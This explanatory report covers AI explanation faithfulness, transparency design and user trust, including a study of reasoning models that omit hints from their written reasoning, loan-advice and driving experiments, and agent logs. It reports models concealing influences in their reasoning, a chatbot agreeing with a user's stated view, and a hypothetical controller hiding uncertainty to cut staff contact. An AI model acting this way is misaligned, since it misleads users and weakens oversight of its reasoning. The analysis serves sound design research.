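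Users can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, but researchers can test this by changing the question and seeing whether the answer changes. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and the answer itself placed in data attached to the question. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a faithful explanation would have mentioned the hint.

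Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The accounts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training on difficult problems made the accounts more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off with the model mentioning hints in 28% of cases on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

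Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so these percentages may not apply to current ones. The models could also easily use the hints without writing anything down. In a long calculation, a model may need its written steps to reach the answer, so those steps are less likely to be unrelated to the result. The test is therefore better evidence that written reasoning can omit an important influence than that it is generally worthless.

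Such omissions matter when they concern something the user would want to know. Suppose the woman with the medicines writes, "My sister's a nurse and she thinks these are safe together. Is she right?" The chatbot agrees and explains how the body breaks down each medicine. If the sister's opinion influenced the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the woman will think she has two independent opinions, when the second is partly based on the first.

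### Whether an unfaithful explanation can still help

An unfaithful explanation can still help a user check an answer. When Theta correctly denied that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 440 million for South America. Anyone who confirms those figures can work out that Brazil has about 48% of the total. This check works whether the model did the same division, remembered the answer, or guessed it and found the figures afterwards.

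A faithful explanation, in contrast, may not help someone check the answer. An accurate description of the numerical operations that led a model to write "safe" would give the woman no information about the medicines.

However, an unfaithful explanation is useful only if the user can check its claims and those claims are enough to settle the question. The Brazil example meets both conditions, but the explanation about the medicines may meet neither. The woman probably can't tell whether the body breaks them down in different ways. Even if it does, the answer could be dangerously wrong, because both medicines might lower blood pressure and together they could lower it too far.

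If the chatbot had faithfully said that it was relying on her sister's opinion, she would have known that nobody had checked independently. For a question like hers, a link to a reliable page about the combination would be even better, because she could read the conclusion without having to judge the pharmacology herself.

Users also have to check the explanations, and the experiment with Theta gives little reason to assume that they will. Explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, and most people accepted an answer even when its explanation contradicted it. An explanation can mislead someone who takes its presence as a sign of quality, even if it would help a careful reader.

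Checking one answer isn't enough to decide how far to trust the chatbot on future questions. The argument for that answer can be sound even if the chatbot tends to agree with whatever its users already believe. Users could detect that tendency from a faithful account of how the chatbot reached its answer, but also from a test of how often it is wrong when the user has already stated a view.

Chatbots could also distinguish between supporting an answer and reporting how they reached it. Wording such as "Here are two facts you can check" gives the user a way to test the answer without describing the model's reasoning. Developers should avoid "Here's how I worked it out", which presents the explanation as the model's actual reasoning, unless they have evidence that the explanation is faithful.

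## How much to show, when and at whose request

Users have limited time and attention, so a designer with accurate information to offer still has to decide how much to show, when to show it, whether to wait for the user to ask, and whether to give reasons for relying on the agent or for doubting it. The table applies these choices to the chatbot that answers the woman's questions about her father's medicines.

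| Choice | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | One line about the risk, or the whole leaflet | A longer text takes more effort and can bury the important line |
| Timing | A warning before she gives the tablets, or a summary at the end of the week | An early warning interrupts her, and a late one can't prevent a mistake |
| Initiative | Volunteering the reason, or waiting until she asks | Volunteering distracts people who don't need the reason, and waiting fails people who don't know what to ask |
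| Direction | "Two official sources agree", or "I couldn't find this combination" | Too much reassurance leads her to accept wrong answers, and too much doubt leads her to reject right ones |

### Explanation as a dialogue

Dialogue seems like a good way to decide how much to explain, because users can take only the parts they want. Sun and Sundar (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Interactive Dialogue in Improving User Control*, tested this with 152 people and a text chatbot that assessed their anxiety. One group chose which parts of an explanation to read, another saw the whole explanation at once, and a third saw none.

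People differed in what they wanted to know. Those who could choose understood better how the chatbot assessed anxiety, both on an objective measure and by their own account. They also found the chatbot more transparent and had more affective trust (trust based on feeling) in it.

Users can understand how a system works without knowing when it is wrong. For example, a user may learn that the chatbot adds up answers about worry, sleep and a racing heart, but not realise that an overactive thyroid can cause the same symptoms.

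An experiment at Delft University of Technology tested reliance directly. *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023), a master's thesis, reports the experiment with 245 participants. The published version, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), has 306 because it includes a fifth group.

Each person judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A control group saw only the advice. The other four groups could also explore five kinds of explanation, such as which features mattered most or what small change would reverse the prediction. One group used a dashboard with tabs. Two used chatbots with buttons, one of which also steered people towards the features behind their own first decision. The last group could type any question to a GPT-4 agent.

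The table uses the two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues. A low RAIR indicates under-reliance, and a low RSR indicates over-reliance.

| What people saw with the advice | RAIR | RSR | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Chatbot with buttons | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chatbot with buttons and steering | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
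| GPT-4 agent | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

Every kind of explanation increased over-reliance. The GPT-4 agent increased it significantly more than the dashboard did, but the chatbot with buttons did not. Only the plain chatbot with buttons significantly increased people's acceptance of correct advice. No group made significantly more correct decisions than another, although the groups with conversational explanations spent at least twice as long as the control group.

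According to the paper's abstract, the conversational interface led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the statistical tests found no significant difference in either. The GPT-4 group was worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the features that most influenced the model. He and colleagues suggest that explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something more deeply than they do, but the experiment didn't test this directly. Each person also saw wrong advice on only about three applications, so an individual's RSR depends on very few decisions.

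These results are compatible with Sun and Sundar's. Letting people choose what to read can teach them more about how a system works, while a fluent conversation about a particular recommendation can make that recommendation more persuasive. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) illustrate how this could happen with an imagined travel assistant that justifies its choice of destination by citing what the user said earlier about travelling with a child and liking the outdoors. The user can't tell whether these details shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant fitted them to it afterwards. Mathur and Desai warn that such an explanation can create an unwarranted sense of coherence and encourage over-trust. A static dashboard can't tailor its explanations in this way because it has no access to the user's earlier remarks.

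### Waiting for the user to ask

Drivers have little attention to spare, so driving is a useful test of whether an agent should volunteer its reasons. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon had 30 people use a simulated car that drove itself but sometimes asked them to take over, for example in fog. On the first drive, a small humanoid robot in the car volunteered what was happening and why. On the second, it said only what was happening, and drivers could ask for more. The robot's statements were all accurate for half the drivers and 67% accurate for the other half.

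When the on-demand robot's information was unreliable, drivers complied with fewer requests to take over. Reliability made no significant difference to compliance when the robot volunteered everything. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the extra explanations stopped drivers from adjusting their trust to the robot's reliability. Trust ratings did not differ significantly in any comparison.

But the evidence for this conclusion is weak. Drivers refused only 9 of 240 requests in the whole experiment. The on-demand drive also always came second, so drivers in the low-reliability group had already received inaccurate information during one drive, which could explain why they complied less.

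Refusing to take over may not have been the right response either. The car asked drivers to take over when it had reached its limits. A driver who ignores that request because the robot's explanation was wrong relies more on the automation, in conditions it can't handle. The simulator prevented collisions, so refusing could not lead to a crash.

The experiment is more informative about drawbacks. Drivers reported more effort with the on-demand robot, and nine of the 30 never asked it for more information. Eighteen preferred the robot that volunteered everything. Some said having to ask for information during a takeover could be dangerous, while others found the unrequested information distracting.

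On-demand information also helps only with gaps users know about. The woman with the medicines won't ask whether the chatbot checked a drug database if she assumes it always does. Designers can leave routine reasons for the user to request, but the agent should volunteer facts that contradict what the user probably assumes.

Even a user who asks may not get a useful answer. Mathur and Desai describe Margaret, a 72-year-old whose health app suggests that she mention something to her doctor. She asks why, and the app replies with a list of blood pressure averages and adherence scores. Confused, she puts the phone down and says nothing at her next appointment. The scenario is a composite based on earlier studies of older adults, not an experimental result. It illustrates why an on-demand design has to give a first answer the user can follow and an easy way to ask for the next one.

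### Adjusting the display automatically

A system could also adjust how much it shows automatically. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a controller that estimates a person's trust and workload from their behaviour and adjusts the display accordingly.

Participants in their online simulation searched buildings that might contain gunmen. Before each search they chose light armour, which took 3 seconds, or heavy armour, which took 7. Meeting gunmen in light armour added a 20-second penalty for injury. A robot surveyed the building and recommended which armour to wear, and it was right 70% of the time. Its display had three levels:

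- low transparency, with only the robot's finding and its recommendation
- medium transparency, which added a bar showing how much danger its sensors detected
- high transparency, which added seven thermal images that participants could examine themselves

The controller uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true state is hidden. Here the hidden state is the person's trust and workload, each of which is either low or high. The controller observes whether the person accepts the recommendation and how long they take to respond.

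Akash and colleagues first estimated the model from 196 people who had used all three displays. They assumed that trust affects only acceptance and that workload affects only response time. In the model, a person with high trust accepts a recommendation 98% of the time, and a person with low trust rejects it more than 99% of the time. A response in under about 1.2 seconds points to low workload. The model also gives the probability that a person will move from one state of trust and workload to another, depending on the display, the recommendation and whether the robot was right last time.

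The controller then repeats a cycle for each building. After the person responds, it updates the probability of each state:

new probability of state s′ ∝ P(response | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Here b(s) is the previous probability of state s, and a stands for the display, the recommendation and the robot's last result. The sum predicts the person's current state, and the first term corrects the prediction using what the person did. For example, if the controller predicts an 87% chance of high trust and the person rejects the recommendation, the estimate falls to about 13%.

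For the next building, the controller chooses the display that maximises:

Σ b(s) × Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the controller can expect, now and later, from using a display when the person is in state s. The reward combines two scores, both in seconds lost:

R = ζ × (decision score) + (1 − ζ) × (response-time score)

The decision score counts the time spent searching and recovering from injury. The weight ζ sets how much good decisions matter compared with quick ones. At ζ = 0.50, the controller never shows the thermal images, because they slow people down. At ζ = 0.91 and 0.95, it shows them when it estimates that the person's trust is very likely high, so that the person can catch the robot's mistakes.

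Akash and colleagues tested these three settings with another 197 people. Among the fixed displays, high transparency produced the best decisions and the slowest responses. The adaptive displays fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures. The setting of 0.91 led to better but slower decisions than the fixed medium display. The method therefore let designers choose a compromise between accuracy and speed.

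The model's measure of trust is almost the same as agreement with the advice. Someone who studies the thermal images, sees no gunmen and accepts the advice counts as having high trust, and so does someone who accepts it without looking. A slow response may reflect high workload, but it may also reflect careful thought or an interruption. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that trust and workload may affect each other. They also acknowledge that the model doesn't account for sudden changes in the display, because they estimated it from people whose display stayed the same throughout a mission.

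### Who should set the reward

The reward in this experiment sensibly depends on the consequences of decisions and not on whether people obey the robot. But treating an injury as equivalent to 20 seconds is a judgment, and that number determines how much people should rely on the robot.

Gunmen were present in half the buildings, so when the robot recommended light armour there was a 70% chance that the building was safe. A participant who followed that advice without other evidence would lose 9 seconds on average (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), compared with 7 for wearing heavy armour, so ignoring the robot would be better. If the injury penalty were 10 seconds, the participant would lose only 6 seconds on average by following the advice, which would then be the better choice even though the robot's accuracy had not changed.

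In a commercial product, the company would normally set the reward. Suppose the shop with the refund chatbot rewards its controller for keeping customers away from human staff. The controller might learn that customers ask for a person when they see that a refund date is uncertain, and stop showing the uncertainty. This would harm customers even though the controller was adapting transparency to each of them as designed.

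The people who would be harmed by a wrong decision have the best claim to set the balance. Few of them could choose a value for ζ, but they could choose between a "quick" and a "careful" mode. The controller should not be able to hide certain information, such as a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, and in medicine a regulator is better placed than a company to decide which information that should be. Users also need to know that the display changes. Otherwise they may take a missing warning as a sign of safety when the controller left it out to save them time.

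### Giving people reasons to trust less

Most designers try to raise trust. Dubiel, Daronnat and Leiva (2022), in *Conversational Agents Trust Calibration*, argue that an agent should sometimes lower it, especially when it handles money. They cite a study in which simple features such as a human-sounding name made people more willing to share banking details. They make four proposals, with invented conversations to illustrate them:

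- Users should control the agent's features. They could turn off unrequested recommendations, or choose a voice that sounds plainly synthetic.
- The agent should prompt reflection. When someone orders fast food for the fourth time in a week, it could ask why and suggest alternatives.
- The agent should explain its defaults. Before booking a cinema ticket, it could mention that the company reserves expensive leather seats unless the customer objects.
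- The agent should help users examine its results. It could show several flights on a screen and admit that it can't search every provider, with a hesitant "em" to signal uncertainty.

Dubiel and colleagues did not test these proposals, which would affect trust in different ways. The cinema and flight examples give the user a specific, true reason for doubt. In the cinema example, a user who learns about the seats can ask for a cheaper one and pay $18 instead of $25. The question about fast food challenges the user's choice rather than the agent's reliability, since the agent would have ordered the right burger. Dubiel and colleagues accept that people may find this confrontational. The hesitation adds little, because the user already knows what to do from the plain statement that the agent can't search every provider.

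Lowering trust in all of an assistant's answers can do harm. In the earlier example of 100 questions, a user who had always relied on the assistant would do worse if a general warning led them to ignore a random half of its answers, but better if a warning appeared only on the unusual questions.

### Agents that act over many steps

A user can check an answer before acting on it, but an agent that sends emails or books travel may already have acted by the time the user looks. These agents work through tool calls, which are requests from the language model to other software, such as to search a database or submit a form. The designer has to decide whether the agent should make each call automatically or ask the user first.

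*Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a chatbot with employed adults in Germany, who asked it to file a business trip request. One version submitted the request as soon as it had enough information, while the other showed the details and waited for confirmation. Among the 462 people in the analysis, the versions did not differ significantly in trust, autonomy, perceived transparency, ease of use or usefulness. A small difference appeared only when the researchers analysed all five ratings together.

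In the study by Hennekeuser and colleagues, people did not find the chatbot clearly more transparent when it showed them what it was about to do. But the study measured only perceptions, and a confirmation step is mainly useful for catching mistakes. If the chatbot had entered the wrong date, the version with this step would have given people a chance to notice before it submitted the form. The trip was also fictional, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them.

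Coding agents often ask for approval in a command-line window, where all communication is text. *Terminal Is All You Need* (De Masi, 2026) describes a developer asking an agent to fix a login bug. The agent lists the file it is reading, reports a missing check, shows the proposed code change and waits for a yes or no. De Masi argues that this stream of text makes oversight easier because it serves as the conversation, the explanation, the record and the point of approval. An agent that clicks through a graphical program leaves no such record unless designers add one.

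This argument rests on theory and on the popularity of such tools. De Masi proposes an experiment to test it, comparing people who oversee an agent through text with people who watch an opaque replay of its clicks. The advantage also depends on the reader. A programmer can judge the proposed change, but someone who can't read code can judge only the description that the agent's language model wrote, so approving the change may mean little more than trusting the agent.

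Asking for approval also takes time and attention. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that frequent confirmations interrupt the work, while a check left until the end lets errors accumulate and makes them harder to fix. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to ask before steps the user can't undo, such as a payment, and carry out the others without asking. The paper also cites a study in which developers did little real-time monitoring of coding agents and mostly reviewed the work afterwards.

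### Why a full log can leave a user understanding less

Wu and colleagues use the term process transparency for how an agent reveals its plans, actions, tool use and intermediate states. They report that even developers found raw logs too wordy for diagnosing faults, and that more detail can make an agent's behaviour harder to understand.

Suppose the woman asks an agent to reorder her father's medicines and update his reminders. His folder holds a list from March and one from June, written after his doctor stopped one of the drugs. The agent opens the March list, and every later step goes smoothly. The agent's log is 300 lines long and contains no false statements.

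The line that matters records that the agent opened the March list, but it looks like all the others. No line records that the agent ignored the June list, because a log shows what happened, not what should have happened. Almost all the other lines report successes. Before reading the log, she knew that she hadn't checked the agent's work, but afterwards she may believe that she has and that the agent used the current list.

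Wu and colleagues tested an alternative called Trace2Flow, which turns a finished log into a diagram of connected steps. Users can open any step to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed tasks such as screening job applications, with and without the diagram. With it, they understood the agent's work better and found more errors, including some that were hard or impossible to detect from the final result. They succeeded mainly when they compared several kinds of evidence, so they still had to check the work themselves.

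A diagram can make an omission easier to see. One task was to add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet after removing any that were already there. If an agent skips the removal, a reader who knows the task can notice that one of about ten steps is missing, which is much harder in a log of several hundred lines. But every run participants reviewed contained an error, so the study can't show whether the diagram would also lead people to reject sound work. A language model helps draw the diagram. Trace2Flow limits the model to operations that match the log, which reduces the risk of invented steps but doesn't guarantee that the model connects the steps correctly.

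The full log is still useful to other people. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, an interview study of 13 people building multi-agent systems at a large technology company, one developer wanted to know what each agent knew every time it made a decision. Other interviewees thought users mainly needed a summary of what the system does and where its limits are. According to the study, details meant for developers may overwhelm users, while a summary for users may omit what an auditor needs.

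One interviewee described a "catch-22" in which transparency matters for trust in the long run, but new customers first want proof that the system works and may not ask for transparency until they depend on it. Another said developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then it is too late to record what the agent did, so developers have to keep a full log from the start, even if hardly anyone reads it.

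For the woman, a short notice before the agent places the order would be more useful: "I'm using the medicine list from March. There's a newer one from June." Ordinary software could produce it by comparing the dates of the two files, without asking the language model to describe its own work. She could then correct the order before paying, and a pharmacist could still open the log later to see what had happened.
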